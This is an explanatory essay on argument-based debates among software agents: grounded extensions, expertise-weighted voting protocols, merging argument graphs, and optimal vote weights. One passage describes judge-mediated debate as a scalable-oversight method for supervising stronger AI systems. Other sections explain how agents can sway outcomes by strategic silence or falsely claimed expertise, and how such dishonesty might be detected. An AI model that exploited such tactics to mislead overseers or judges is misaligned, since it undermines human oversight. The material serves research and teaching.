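# Debate between AI agents with different expertise and conflicting opinions

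## What is an argument-based debate, and how is its outcome computed?

An argument-based debate is an exchange in which participants who disagree about a claim argue for and against it, under rules that determine how the exchange ends and who wins. The participants may be people or software agents, which are programs that act on their own information and goals. Research on such debates belongs to formal argumentation, a field shared by logic and artificial intelligence. In *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Prakken divides the field into work on inference, which covers what conclusions follow from incomplete or contradictory information, and work on dialogue, which covers how parties can resolve a conflict of opinion by talking. A debate between agents needs both a way to compute which arguments withstand counterarguments and rules about who may add what and when.

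### Arguments, attacks and the grounded extension

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives a short example. Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but says newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable sources on technical matters. Olga then raises a different objection, that the car has a very high maximum speed, and Paul gives up his claim.

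*Interaction in Multiagent Systems* (Bonzon, 2024) describes the argument graph from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) as the most popular way to represent an exchange like this one. Each argument is a point in the graph, and each attack is an arrow from one point to another. An arrow from x to y means that y fails if x stands. The computation uses only these points and arrows, not what the arguments are made of.

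Let a be Paul's point about unreliable newspapers, b the newspaper reports, c the airbag argument for safety, and d the high maximum speed. Before Olga's last objection, the graph is a chain in which a attacks b and b attacks c. Nothing attacks a, so a is accepted. Since a attacks b, b is rejected, and c is accepted because b was its only attacker. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, calls this effect reinstatement. Someone who looked only at c's direct attackers would miss it and reject c.

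Dung's definitions turn that reasoning into a procedure. A set S of arguments defends an argument x if, for every attacker of x, S contains something that attacks the attacker. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set, which defends exactly the arguments that have no attackers, and apply F repeatedly until nothing new appears. In a finite graph, the set at which this process comes to rest is the grounded extension, or formally the least fixed point of F. For the chain:

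- F(∅) = {a}
- F({a}) = {a, c}
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}, so the grounded extension is {a, c}.

Now add Olga's last objection, d, which attacks c and has no attacker:

- F(∅) = {a, d}
- F({a, d}) = {a, d}, so the grounded extension is {a, d}.

Argument a still defeats b, but c is now rejected because d also attacks it and no argument attacks d. A single unanswered attack is enough to reject an argument, however many other attacks on it have been defeated. The computed outcome matches what Paul does in the conversation.

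The grounded extension is the cautious option. There is always exactly one, but it can be empty. In Dung's standard example, two arguments attack each other: Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. No third argument defends either one, so the grounded extension contains neither. Dung also defined bolder rules. One of them, the preferred extension, selects the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and counter every attack from outside. In this example it gives two sets, one for each argument, and no way to choose between them.

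Caminada expresses the same idea with three labels. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are out, "out" if at least one attacker is in, and "undecided" otherwise. The grounded rule leaves as many arguments undecided as possible. In the car example, the labels depend on which attacks are drawn between c and d. If only d attacks c, then c is out. Someone might instead hold that c and d attack each other because their conclusions are opposite, and then both are undecided. Paul fails to establish c in either case, but in the second case Olga also fails to establish d.

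The computed outcome depends on which arguments and attacks are in the graph, not on whether the arguments are true. In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about which government is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the other's government does not recognise his own, and the second returns the complaint, which leaves them deadlocked. The first then calls the other government a terrorist government, as a reason for not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, he wins. Nothing in the graph attacks his new argument, so the grounded extension starts empty, gains that argument, and then gains his original complaint. The result would be the same if the accusation were false and the second speaker had run out of time to answer it.

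### From a graph to a debate

The rules for how agents build or contest such a graph come from the study of persuasion dialogues, in which people or agents who disagree try to settle the matter by winning one another over. Scholars studied such systems in medieval times, and Prakken dates the modern formal work to two publications by Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971. Douglas Walton later named persuasion dialogues and distinguished them by purpose from negotiation, deliberation, inquiry, information seeking and quarrelling.

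Prakken treats a persuasion dialogue as a game. Its rules specify who takes part and in what role, which moves are legal at each point, how turns pass, when the dialogue ends, and how its course determines the winner. Participants choose their own strategies within these rules. Most early protocols were for two parties. Bonzon and Maudet introduced a simple protocol for larger groups in *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion* (2011). Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues applied the idea to experts in *Empirical Evaluation of Strategies for Multiparty Argumentative Debates* (2014).

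In the model of Kontarinis and colleagues, all agents know the same arguments and disagree only about some of the attacks between them. For example, everyone may know the car's maximum speed but disagree over whether it counts against the car's safety. Bonzon mentions that agents may disagree because they have different underlying preferences or because they trust a source to different degrees. Each agent therefore has a private argument graph, made up of the attacks it believes in.

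The debate is about a single argument, called the issue. Agents whose private graphs have the issue in the grounded extension form the group PRO, and all other agents form CON. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, so each agent belongs to exactly one group. This definition puts the burden of proof on PRO, because an agent whose private graph leaves the issue undecided belongs to CON.

The protocol of Kontarinis and colleagues has five parts:

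- Participants: a finite number of agents, each either PRO or CON.
- Turns: the agents move one after another, round and round in a fixed order.
- Permitted moves: an agent may vote for a disputed attack that it believes in, vote against one that it does not believe in, or pass. It may not vote twice on the same attack.
- Stopping rule: the debate ends when every agent has passed in succession.
- Winning rule: PRO wins if the issue is in the grounded extension of the final shared graph, and CON wins if it is not.

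The shared graph comes from the gameboard, a common record of the agents' votes, weighted by each voter's expertise. A disputed attack is kept only if the weighted votes for it exceed those against it, while undisputed attacks stay on the gameboard throughout. The debate must end because no agent can vote twice on the same attack. For example, three agents with two disputed attacks can cast at most six votes.

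The rules on permitted moves forbid lying but allow silence, so an agent that believes in an attack that would hurt its own side can choose never to vote on it. The final gameboard may therefore differ from the merged graph, which would result if every agent voted on every disputed attack. This alone can cause a side to win the debate even though the group's pooled opinion is against it, regardless of which side is factually correct.

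### What an agent knows and what it concludes

In this model, an agent's expertise is a set of topics. Its opinion is separate and consists of its private graph and the conclusion that follows from it. Kontarinis and colleagues illustrate the model with three agents and the same four arguments and three attacks as in the finished car example, with c as the issue. All three agree that b attacks c but disagree about whether a attacks b and whether d attacks c.

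| Agent | Topics it knows | Attacks it believes in | Arguments it accepts | Side on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | a on b, b on c | a, c, d | PRO |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | b on c, d on c | a, b, d | CON |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | b on c | a, b, d | CON |

Agents 1 and 2 share a topic but reach opposite conclusions about c. Agents 2 and 3 have no topic in common but reach the same conclusion for different reasons, since Agent 2 thinks two arguments count against c and Agent 3 thinks only one does. We therefore can't tell from an agent's expertise alone which side it will take, and two agents can agree without having the same knowledge or reasons.

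What an agent argues in public can differ from both. Prakken separates a participant's commitments, the positions it has publicly taken, from its beliefs. His example is a defendant who maintains his innocence while knowing he is guilty. The voting model bans lying, which keeps commitments close to beliefs. In some of the debates that researchers stage between AI systems, commitments and beliefs are far apart because the experimenter assigns each debater the answer it must defend.

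### Three practices that share a name

Researchers use "debate" to mean several things, and voting on a gameboard is one of them. This kind of debate is meant to draw a collective conclusion from experts who contradict one another, and Bonzon sees online debate platforms as an application. The votes determine which attacks hold, and the result is then computed from those attacks using the grounded extension, so no person has to decide it.

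In judge-mediated debate, two sides argue for opposed answers and a judge chooses between them. The judge is a person or an AI model that knows less than the debaters, or is less able, and must decide based on what they say. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this format in 2018 as a way of supervising AI systems. There is usually no argument graph, and the judge decides by reading ordinary prose instead of applying a mechanical rule. Prakken's scheme covers such cases by distinguishing dialogues that end when one side gives in from those that a third party can settle over a participant's continued objection, as a court does when it convicts a defendant who still claims to be innocent. On a gameboard, a wrong result comes from wrong or missing votes, or from a poor stock of arguments. In judge-mediated debate, it can also come from the judge, who may misread a sound argument or be persuaded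 by a bad one.

In peer debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds to reach a better joint answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, also distinguishes this use of debate, for generating answers, from debate for oversight, in which a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers it might be unable to produce or check alone. Peer debate has no gameboard or outside judge, so the models must settle on a result themselves, and they can do so in many ways. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven, including majority voting and unanimous consensus, and changed only one variable at a time because earlier studies had altered several at once.

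Because these methods are all called debate, people confuse their results when citing them. Evidence that a group of models answers more accurately after discussion does not show that a weaker judge can tell which of two stronger debaters is right. Neither finding is much evidence about whether a gameboard reflects what its experts know.

### Why a weaker overseer might want opposed experts

Judge-mediated debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. Developers train language models partly by rating their answers, and a rating is only as good as the rater's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the central difficulty as getting reliable ratings when human supervision is scarce, limited, or less capable than the system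 it oversees.

The overseer could ask the stronger system to explain itself. In this arrangement, called consultancy, one expert argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate, since adding a second advocate is only worthwhile if the debate does better than a single one. Consultancy looks worse than it needs to if the experimenter forces the expert to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Elasky and colleagues therefore use open consultancy, in which the expert chooses its own answer and argues for it.

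A judge who listens to a lone expert hears only reasons to agree. An opponent has a motive to look for faults, and checking a specific fault is often much easier than finding it. For example, a judge who could neither write a long computer program nor spot the mistake in it may still be able to trace what it does on one input where the critic says it gives the wrong result. An opponent also helps when the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot, because the opponent has good reason to quote an awkward passage that a lone advocate could leave out.

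Both advantages depend on the people or models involved. The critic needs enough expertise to see errors that the judge would miss, and merely taking the other side is not enough. The judge has to check the critic's objection rather than just note that it was raised.

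## How much does each expert's vote count?

A gameboard uses a formula to turn the agents' votes on each disputed attack into a verdict, so the outcome can depend on how much weight each agent's vote gets. In the 2014 model of Kontarinis and colleagues, a vote's weight is the number of relevant topics the voter knows. This is easy to compute and to explain to participants, but a voter can know many topics and still be wrong.

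### From topics to a verdict

The model starts from a master graph, which contains every attack the agents could argue about. Agents cannot add attacks to this graph or vote on the undisputed ones, called fixed attacks.

Each argument has topic labels from the same list as the topics in an agent's expertise. An attack by one argument on another has the topics of both, and a topic they share counts once.

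Every disputed attack has an evaluation vector, a row of numbers that start at zero, one for each of the attack's topics. An agent's vote for the attack adds one to the entry for each topic the agent knows, and a vote against subtracts one. An agent that knows none of the topics may still vote, but its vote doesn't change the vector.

The attack holds if the entries add up to more than zero and fails otherwise. An attack therefore fails if the vote is tied or there are no votes. A failed attack helps PRO if its target is the issue and CON if its target is one of the issue's attackers.

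Kontarinis and colleagues point out that a designer could turn the vector into a verdict in other ways, and the choice can change the verdict. Suppose an expert in topics 1 and 2 votes for an attack, and three experts in topic 3 vote against it. The vector is (1, 1, −3) and its sum is −1, so the attack fails, although expert opinion favours it on two of the three topics. A rule that took the majority view within each topic and then counted topics would keep the attack.

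### The car debate in numbers

Kontarinis and colleagues apply the model to the three agents and four arguments already described. Argument a attacks b, b attacks c, and d attacks c, which is the issue. Only b's attack on c is fixed. They don't say what the topics are, but in the car example topic 1 can be the press, topic 2 airbags, topic 3 crash safety and topic 4 speed. Argument a concerns topics 1, 2 and 3, b concerns topic 2, c concerns topics 2 and 3, and d concerns topic 4.

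The table shows how each agent would vote if it voted honestly on both disputed attacks, and how much each vote would weigh.

| Agent | Topics it knows | Does a attack b? (topics 1, 2, 3) | Does d attack c? (topics 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PRO) | press, airbags | for, weight 2 | against, weight 1 |
| 2 (CON) | airbags, crash safety | against, weight 2 | for, weight 2 |
| 3 (CON) | press, speed | against, weight 1 | against, weight 1 |

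In the example, the agents don't cast all six votes. Agent 1 votes that a attacks b, which makes the vector (1, 1, 0). Agent 2 votes against, which changes it to (1, 0, −1), and agent 3 does the same, which changes it to (0, 0, −1). Its entries sum to −1, so the attack fails. Only agent 2 votes on whether d attacks c, and it votes in favor. That vector is (1, 1, 0), which sums to 2, so the attack holds.

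In the resulting graph, b and d both attack c. Nothing attacks b or d, so c is outside the grounded extension and CON wins.

The protocol allows one move per turn. In one possible run of this exchange, all three agents vote on a's attack on b in the first round. Agent 1 then passes, agent 2 votes for d's attack on c, and agents 3, 1 and 2 pass. These three passes in a row end the debate after eight moves.

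Agent 3 does not believe that d attacks c and could have voted against the attack. But it belongs to CON and is already getting the result it wants, so it has no reason to vote. The final gameboard therefore contains an attack that two of the three agents reject.

### What silence changes

Kontarinis and colleagues' example stops there, but their rules also determine the result if the same agents vote differently. If agent 2 stays silent throughout, agent 1's two relevant topics outweigh agent 3's one in the vote on a's attack on b. The vector is (0, 1, 0), the sum is 1, and the attack holds. If nobody votes for d's attack on c, that attack fails. The only remaining attacker of c is b, which a defeats, so c is in the grounded extension. PRO then wins because of agent 1's vote, even though two of the three agents think c should fail.

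Even if agent 2 did not vote on a's attack on b, c could still fail. If agent 2 voted for d's attack on c, that attack would hold and c would fail, unless both other agents voted against that attack and brought its sum down to zero.

Now suppose everyone votes on everything. The result for a's attack on b doesn't change, because all three agents had already voted on it. For d's attack on c, the vector becomes (0, 1, −1), which sums to zero, so the attack is removed. But c still fails because b attacks it and nothing defeats b, so the group reaches the same conclusion about the car, with one fewer reason for it.

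This last graph is the merged graph, which Kontarinis and colleagues use as a benchmark for what the agents collectively think. In their simulations, they call a debate's outcome rational to the extent that it agrees with the merged result. This is a fairly narrow sense of rational, because the merged graph removes the effect of strategic silence but keeps the same expertise weights and mistaken beliefs. Having everyone vote does not help if agent 1 is the only one who is right about newspapers.

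### An earlier rule that counts shared topics twice

Two years earlier, Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues, in *Picking the Right Expert to Make a Debate Uncontroversial*, had used a different weight. It distinguishes topics that both arguments share from topics that appear in only one of them:

impact = 2 × (shared topics the agent knows) + (unshared topics the agent knows)

We get the same number by counting the topics the agent knows in each argument and adding the two counts. The 2014 rule merges the lists of topics before counting, so the two rules can give different weights only when the arguments share a topic.

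In the 2012 paper's example, a conference committee is deciding whether to accept a submission. Reviewer 1 argues that the submission presents an elegant and cognitively plausible formalism. Reviewer 2 objects that reasoning with it would take too much computation. Reviewer 3 replies that good approximation methods exist for similar problems in machine learning. The objection and the reply both concern computational complexity, and the reply also concerns machine learning. Reviewer 3 knows both topics and votes for the reply's attack on the objection with an impact of 3, made up of 2 for complexity and 1 for machine learning. Reviewer 2 knows only complexity and concedes the point, voting for the attack with an impact of 2. Reviewer 1 votes against it but knows neither topic, so that vote has an impact of zero. The total is 5, so the attack holds.

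Reviewer 2 also objects that the formalism contains imperfections. This objection concerns knowledge representation, while the case for the paper concerns both knowledge representation and cognitive science. Only reviewer 2 votes on this attack, with an impact of 2, so it defeats the case for the paper. Reviewer 1 knows both topics, so reviewer 1's vote against the attack would have had an impact of 3 and reversed the result.

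In the car debate, the 2012 rule changes some weights but none of the verdicts. For a's attack on b, agents 1 and 2 now have an impact of 3 each and agent 3 has an impact of 1, so the sum is still −1. Nothing changes between d and c because they share no topic.

A smaller example shows how the two rules can give different results. Suppose argument a concerns the press and airbags, and argument b concerns only airbags. An airbag expert votes that a attacks b, and a press expert votes that it does not. Under the 2014 rule, each vote weighs 1, so the sum is 0 and the attack fails. Under the 2012 rule, the airbag expert's vote counts double, so the sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and the attack holds. If b is the issue and nothing else attacks it, b is accepted under the 2014 rule but rejected under the 2012 rule.

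It isn't obvious which result is better. Someone who knows the shared topic can understand something of both arguments, which is a reason to give that person more say. But if argument a is that newspapers are unreliable about airbags, whether it defeats a newspaper report may depend mostly on how newspapers work, which the press expert is better able to judge. Kontarinis and colleagues present the factor of two as one simple choice among many. They also state that they assume "independence of expertise", meaning that one expert who knows two topics counts as much as two experts who know one each.

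### What the topic count takes on trust

Both rules require the designer to fix a list of topics in advance, and how the designer divides the subject can decide a vote. In the earlier case where all three agents vote on d's attack on c, the sum is zero. If the designer splits crash safety into crash testing and injury medicine, and c concerns both and agent 2 knows both, then agent 2's vote weighs 3 instead of 2. The sum becomes 1 and the attack holds, even though no agent's knowledge or opinion has changed.

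Applying the rules also requires knowing which topics each agent has mastered. Bonzon still assumed this was known when restating the 2012 procedure in 2024. On a real platform, participants would often report their own expertise, as reviewers do by choosing keywords in the conference example, and they could exaggerate it.

An agent can change the outcome of the car debate by falsely claiming expertise. Suppose agent 3 is absent and agents 1 and 2 vote on both disputed attacks. If they declare their expertise honestly, a's attack on b gets 2 − 2 = 0 and fails, d's attack on c gets 2 − 1 = 1 and holds, and c is out. If agent 1 falsely claims to know crash safety as well, a's attack on b gets 3 − 2 = 1 and holds, d's attack on c gets 2 − 2 = 0 and fails, and c is in. PRO then wins although every vote was truthful, so the ban on false votes does not prevent this. If agent 3 had also voted, the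 same false claim would only have produced a tie on a's attack on b, and c would still have been out.

An agent never loses voting weight by claiming expertise in an extra topic, so an agent that wants to win has a reason to claim every topic. If all agents do this, they all have the same weight on any given attack, and the expertise system becomes an ordinary majority vote. A committee looking for one more expert also has a reason not to favor candidates who claim many topics, since Kontarinis and colleagues warn that the extra weight may unsettle an attack that was previously secure.

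### Can a debate system spot dishonest agents?

Truthful voting is also hard to enforce, because nobody can inspect an agent's private graph. Kontarinis and colleagues acknowledge that participants in real debates are rarely completely truthful. In *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, Kontarinis and Toni (2015) dropped the assumption of truthfulness and tried to identify dishonest participants from what they do in public.

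The model does not include votes or expertise. Users take turns adding links that show one argument attacking or supporting another, and the system computes a score between 0 and 1 for the issue. A user lies by adding a link it does not believe in. It hides a link it does believe in by passing when adding that link would have changed the score.

Kontarinis and Toni measure each user's activity, opinionatedness and classifiability. Activity is the share of a user's turns in which the user adds something. Opinionatedness is how one-sided the user's effect on the issue's score has been. For example, someone who raises the score by 0.5 and later lowers it by 0.5 gets zero. Classifiability is how closely the user's contributions match those of the nearest known camp. They predict that above-average liars will be unusually active, one-sided and hard to classify, and that above-average hiders will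 be one-sided but inactive.

The simulation covered 100,000 debates with 12 users each. Every debate had three camps, and each camp contained one honest user, one who could lie, one who could hide, and one who could do both. The test flagged 237,237 users as above-average liars and was right about 163,408 of them, or 69%. It missed 236,082 above-average liars, or 59% of the total. For hiding, 52% of the flags were correct, and the test caught 54% of the above-average hiders. These results are clearly better than guessing, since about a third of users were above-average liars and about a third were above-average hiders.

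The test is not good enough to justify taking away anyone's vote, and Kontarinis and Toni propose it only as a way to raise suspicion. All the users were simulated and followed strategies that the researchers had written. Under the 2014 voting rules, hiding is also not an offence. The test has a further problem specific to debates between experts. An expert who knows something that nobody else knows will fit none of the known camps. If that expert is also active and consistently argues one way, the test will flag them as a liar even if they are honest.

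### What weights would be best?

Representing expertise as a set of topics makes it all or nothing. Someone who has taken one course on airbags gets the same weight as someone who has designed them for twenty years if both list the topic. The obvious alternative is to weight voters by how often they are right.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the optimal weights for a yes-or-no question, and refer to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) for the proof. Suppose both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, voter i is right with probability p, and the voters' errors are independent. If the true answer is yes, voter i says yes with probability p. If the true answer is no, voter i says yes with probability 1 − p. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount.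 Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group is most likely to be right if it adds up the votes with the weights

w = log(p/(1 − p))

and picks the side with the larger total. With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because the group learns something by believing the opposite.

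Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group of five, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the two best members decide alone. A vote with optimal weights is right 92.7% of the time. With these weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

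The weights of topic-counting rules are optimal only if each additional topic multiplies a voter's odds of being right by the same factor. With a factor of 1.5, for example, the 2014 rule would be optimal only if voters were right exactly 50% of the time when they knew none of an attack's topics, 60% when they knew one, 69% when they knew two, and 77% when they knew three. The model does not require accuracy to follow this pattern. A specialist might know one of three topics and be right 90% of the time, while a generalist knows all three and is right 60% of the time. If they disagree, counting topics favors the generalist by 3 to 1, but the optimal weights favor the specialist by 2.20 to 0.41.

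Researchers now apply the log-odds rule to groups of language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that a plain majority vote is optimal when all the models are equally accurate, which covers the common practice of asking one model the same question several times. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a version for questions with more than two possible answers. Each model's weight is log(pm/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy and m is the number of wrong answers it could choose. A model that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight when there are four possible answers, because it beats random guessing, but a negative weight on a yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack holds.

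### Using the weights without knowing the accuracies

One objection is that nobody knows how likely each expert is to be right. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, call the assumption that we know these probabilities exactly "highly unrealistic". Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating them from each expert's track record or, if there is none, having the experts rate one another. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimates the reliability of language models from their answers, without an answer key.

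Rough estimates of each expert's accuracy can work surprisingly well. Abramowitz and colleagues consider five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. The optimal weights let the best expert overrule the other four combined, and the group is right 90% of the time. Suppose instead that a chair who is right only 60% of the time sets the weights, based on how likely each expert is to agree with the chair. The best expert then appears to be right only 58% of the time and gets a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20. But the other weights shrink too, the experts' ranking stays the same, and the group is right 89.8% of the time.

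The best defence of counting topics is that the weights don't have to be exact if they rank the experts in roughly the right order. Whether topic counts do that is an empirical question that the 2014 simulations cannot settle. Kontarinis and colleagues chose each agent's topics at random and gave it each disputed attack with a probability of 50%, so knowing more topics had no connection with having better opinions. The simulations also did not specify which disputed attacks really hold.

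### When experts make the same mistakes

Knowing each expert's exact accuracy is not enough to weight their votes correctly if their errors are related. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) states the log-odds rule for groups of language models only under the assumption that their errors are independent. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which one, and each of the other two is right with some fairly high probability. A unanimous vote is therefore always wrong. The group would do better to follow a two-to-one majority and reject a unanimous one, but no system of weights can reproduce that rule.

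Experts on a gameboard who know the same topic may have learned it from the same sources, so their errors may be related. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose errors are related into blocs, finding the best decision rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as if it were one voter. Suppose three airbag experts rely on the same handbook, always vote alike, and are right 70% of the time. A fourth expert has tested airbags independently and is right 80% of the time. If each of the four knows one relevant topic, weighting by topic count favours the three by 3 to 1. Log-odds weights that wrongly treat the three as independent also favour them, by 2.54 to 1.39. Treating them as a single bloc reduces their combined weight to 0.85, so the fourth expert wins.

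## What if the votes conflict or the result is close?

Weights determine how much each expert's vote counts, but a designer must also decide what the experts vote on. They could vote on individual attacks, as on a gameboard, and use the grounded extension to determine the conclusion, or they could vote directly on whether to accept the issue. The two procedures can produce opposite results even when the same experts answer honestly in both.

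### Two procedures, two answers

Bonzon and Maudet show this with three agents and three arguments, a, b and c, where c is the issue. In an example from Maudet's *Playing with Argumentation* (2013), c is a WikiLeaks report of a secret American plan to withdraw from Afghanistan, b is a New York Times statement that the documents are fake, and a is a remark by Noam Chomsky that the media cannot be trusted on military issues.

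The agents disagree about whom to believe. Agent 1 trusts Chomsky most, then WikiLeaks, then the Times, and regards WikiLeaks as a media outlet. For this agent, Chomsky's remark defeats both reports, and the Times does not defeat WikiLeaks. Agent 2 trusts Chomsky most, then the Times, then WikiLeaks, but does not regard WikiLeaks as media. Agent 3 trusts the Times most and thinks Chomsky is always wrong.

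| | Does a attack b? | Does b attack c? | Does a attack c? | Does c stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

Two of the three agents reject c. But taking the majority view on each attack gives a graph in which a attacks b and b attacks c, with no other attacks. In that graph a defeats b, so c stands. The merged graph is identical to the private graph of agent 2, the only agent who accepts c.

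The debate as played gives a third result to compare. In this earlier protocol, each agent's vote on an attack counts as one, whatever its expertise. The two sides take turns, starting with CON, and an agent may move only if the move changes whether c stands. Bonzon and Maudet give this run:

1. Agent 1 asserts that a attacks c, so c fails.
2. Agent 2 votes against that attack. The vote is tied, the attack drops out and c stands again.
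3. Agent 3 asserts that b attacks c, so c fails.
4. Agent 2 asserts that a attacks b, which defends c.
5. Agent 3 votes against that attack, which drops out on a tie. Now c fails, and agent 2 has no move left.

Agent 1 also believes that a attacks b and could restore the attack by two votes to one. But then c would stand, and agent 1 rejects c for another reason, so it says nothing. No other order of moves changes the result, because only agent 2 both believes that a attacks b and wants c to stand, and agent 3 can always cancel agent 2's vote.

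Bonzon and Maudet prove that some sequence of moves leads to the merged result if neither side can both force an attack onto the gameboard and keep that same attack off it. Here CON can do both with a's attack on b. Agent 1 could add it without opposition from PRO, and agent 3 can block it when agent 2 tries to add it. Even when the condition holds, the agents may choose a different sequence and miss the merged result.

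The larger side wins the debate in this example but loses it in another of Bonzon and Maudet's. Again two agents out of three reject c, one because b attacks it and the other because a does. The third agent believes in neither attack and votes against each as it comes up. Both votes end in ties, so both attacks are dropped and the third agent wins the debate. This time the merged graph gives the same result as the debate, and only the vote on conclusions gives the opposite result.

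A merged graph can even support a conclusion that everyone in the group rejects. Suppose three engineers all think a car is unsafe, one because of its brakes, one because of its tyres and one because of its top speed. Each thinks the other two objections are irrelevant. Every attack loses by two votes to one, so the merged graph contains no attack on the claim that the car is safe. If the engineers played out the debate instead, any one of them could raise an objection. The others would have no reason to vote it down, and their strategic silence would preserve the shared opinion that the car is unsafe.

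### The discursive dilemma

The same conflict arises in courts and committees. Legal scholars, beginning with Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, noticed it in jury votes, and philosophers including Christian List and Philip Pettit call it the discursive dilemma. *Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, gives the example of a university department that should grant tenure only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research. If one of three professors thinks a candidate is good enough at both, one only at teaching and one only at research, then each requirement gets two votes, but only one professor would grant tenure.

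In Bovens and Rabinowicz's terms, voting on each requirement is the premise-based procedure, and voting on tenure itself is the conclusion-based procedure. The gameboard is premise-based. The attacks are the premises, and the grounded extension is the rule that combines them.

In formal argumentation, Bonzon and Maudet adopt a general method for merging argument graphs that Coste-Marquis and colleagues gave in 2007. When agents share the same arguments, the method chooses a graph that minimizes the total number of attacks that would have to be added to or removed from the agents' own graphs to match it. In the WikiLeaks example, the merged graph differs from the three private graphs by two, zero and one attacks, and every other graph has a total higher than three. Bonzon and Maudet also report that Coste-Marquis and colleagues argue against voting on conclusions because it discards information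 about the attacks from which the agents derived them.

Closeness to the agents' graphs is a reasonable measure of whether a merged graph represents the group, but it weights every attack equally. A single attack can decide whether the issue is accepted, while several others may have no effect on it. The merged graph that best summarizes the agents' beliefs about attacks can therefore poorly reflect their beliefs about the issue.

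Kontarinis and colleagues compared debates with the merged graph and also measured how often the result matched the conclusion that most agents held privately. They called this measure happiness. The majority conclusion can differ from the merged result both because it counts every agent equally, regardless of expertise, and because it ignores attacks.

### Which procedure finds the truth more often?

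Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the procedures for questions that have a right answer. They assume an odd number of voters, each with the same probability p, above one half, of judging any given requirement correctly. All judgements are independent. The candidate meets each requirement with probability q, independently of the other requirements.

The premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. It gets both requirements right with probability M², where M is the probability that a majority judges one requirement correctly. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group is right for the right reasons only if a majority of voters get both requirements right, which each voter does with probability p². Whenever most voters are right about both requirements, most are right about each one, but most can be right about each one without most being right about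 both.

A group can also reach the truth by mistake. If the candidate is a poor teacher and a good researcher, a voter who gets both wrong will still correctly refuse tenure. Counting those cases as successes, and setting q to one half, their formulas give these results:

| Voters | Accuracy on each requirement | Right decision by voting on premises | Right decision by voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
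| 3 | 60% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| 3 | 80% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 101 | 60% | about 98% | about 75% |

Voting on the conclusion does slightly better in the first row because three fairly weak voters make many mistakes and most candidates do not deserve tenure. It does much worse in the last row. Each voter has only a 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, chance of saying yes to a deserving candidate, so a large department almost always refuses tenure, which is the right decision for three candidates out of four. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based procedure is usually better, with exceptions when there are few voters, competence is low and standards are strict.

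Expert debates often have few participants, so the exceptions matter. The same kind of calculation works for the WikiLeaks graph if we assume that each of the three attacks is equally likely to hold or not. With three agents who are right about each attack 60% of the time, the merged graph gives the right answer on c 64.2% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so 64.7% of the time. If the agents are right 80% of the time, the figures are 87.8% and 86.2%, so the two procedures perform about equally well in both cases.

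The difference is much larger when the experts know different things. Suppose each agent is right about one of the three attacks 90% of the time and guesses about the other two. If the weights let each specialist decide the attack it understands, the group is right about c 88% of the time. If the agents vote on c instead, each must combine one good judgement with two guesses, and the group is right only 68% of the time. Voting on the attacks without weights raises this only to 69%. Most of the gain therefore comes from giving each specialist more weight on the attack it understands, which is only possible if the experts vote on the attacks separately.

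This advantage depends on the gameboard listing the right arguments. If an expert has a good reason to reject the issue but no argument on the gameboard expresses it, the expert can still act on that reason in a vote on the conclusion. Voting on the conclusion also gives agents no reason to stay silent. In a majority vote on c, an agent who wants c to fail has no better option than voting against it, whereas agent 1 in the WikiLeaks debate helps its side by withholding an honest opinion.

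A separate argument for voting on premises does not depend on accuracy. Bovens and Rabinowicz report Pettit's view that people subject to a decision should be able to contest it by questioning its reasons. A vote on each attack leaves a public record of those reasons, whereas a rejected author who knows only that two of three reviewers voted no has nothing specific to answer.

### When is a result too close?

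A narrow result may not satisfy the participants, even when everyone accepts the procedure. Kontarinis and colleagues began their 2012 paper by observing that people are reluctant to accept a decision that could easily have gone the other way. They distinguish controversy in the arguments, as when the rules for accepting arguments allow several conflicting outcomes, from controversy in the vote, as when an attack holds or fails without a clear majority.

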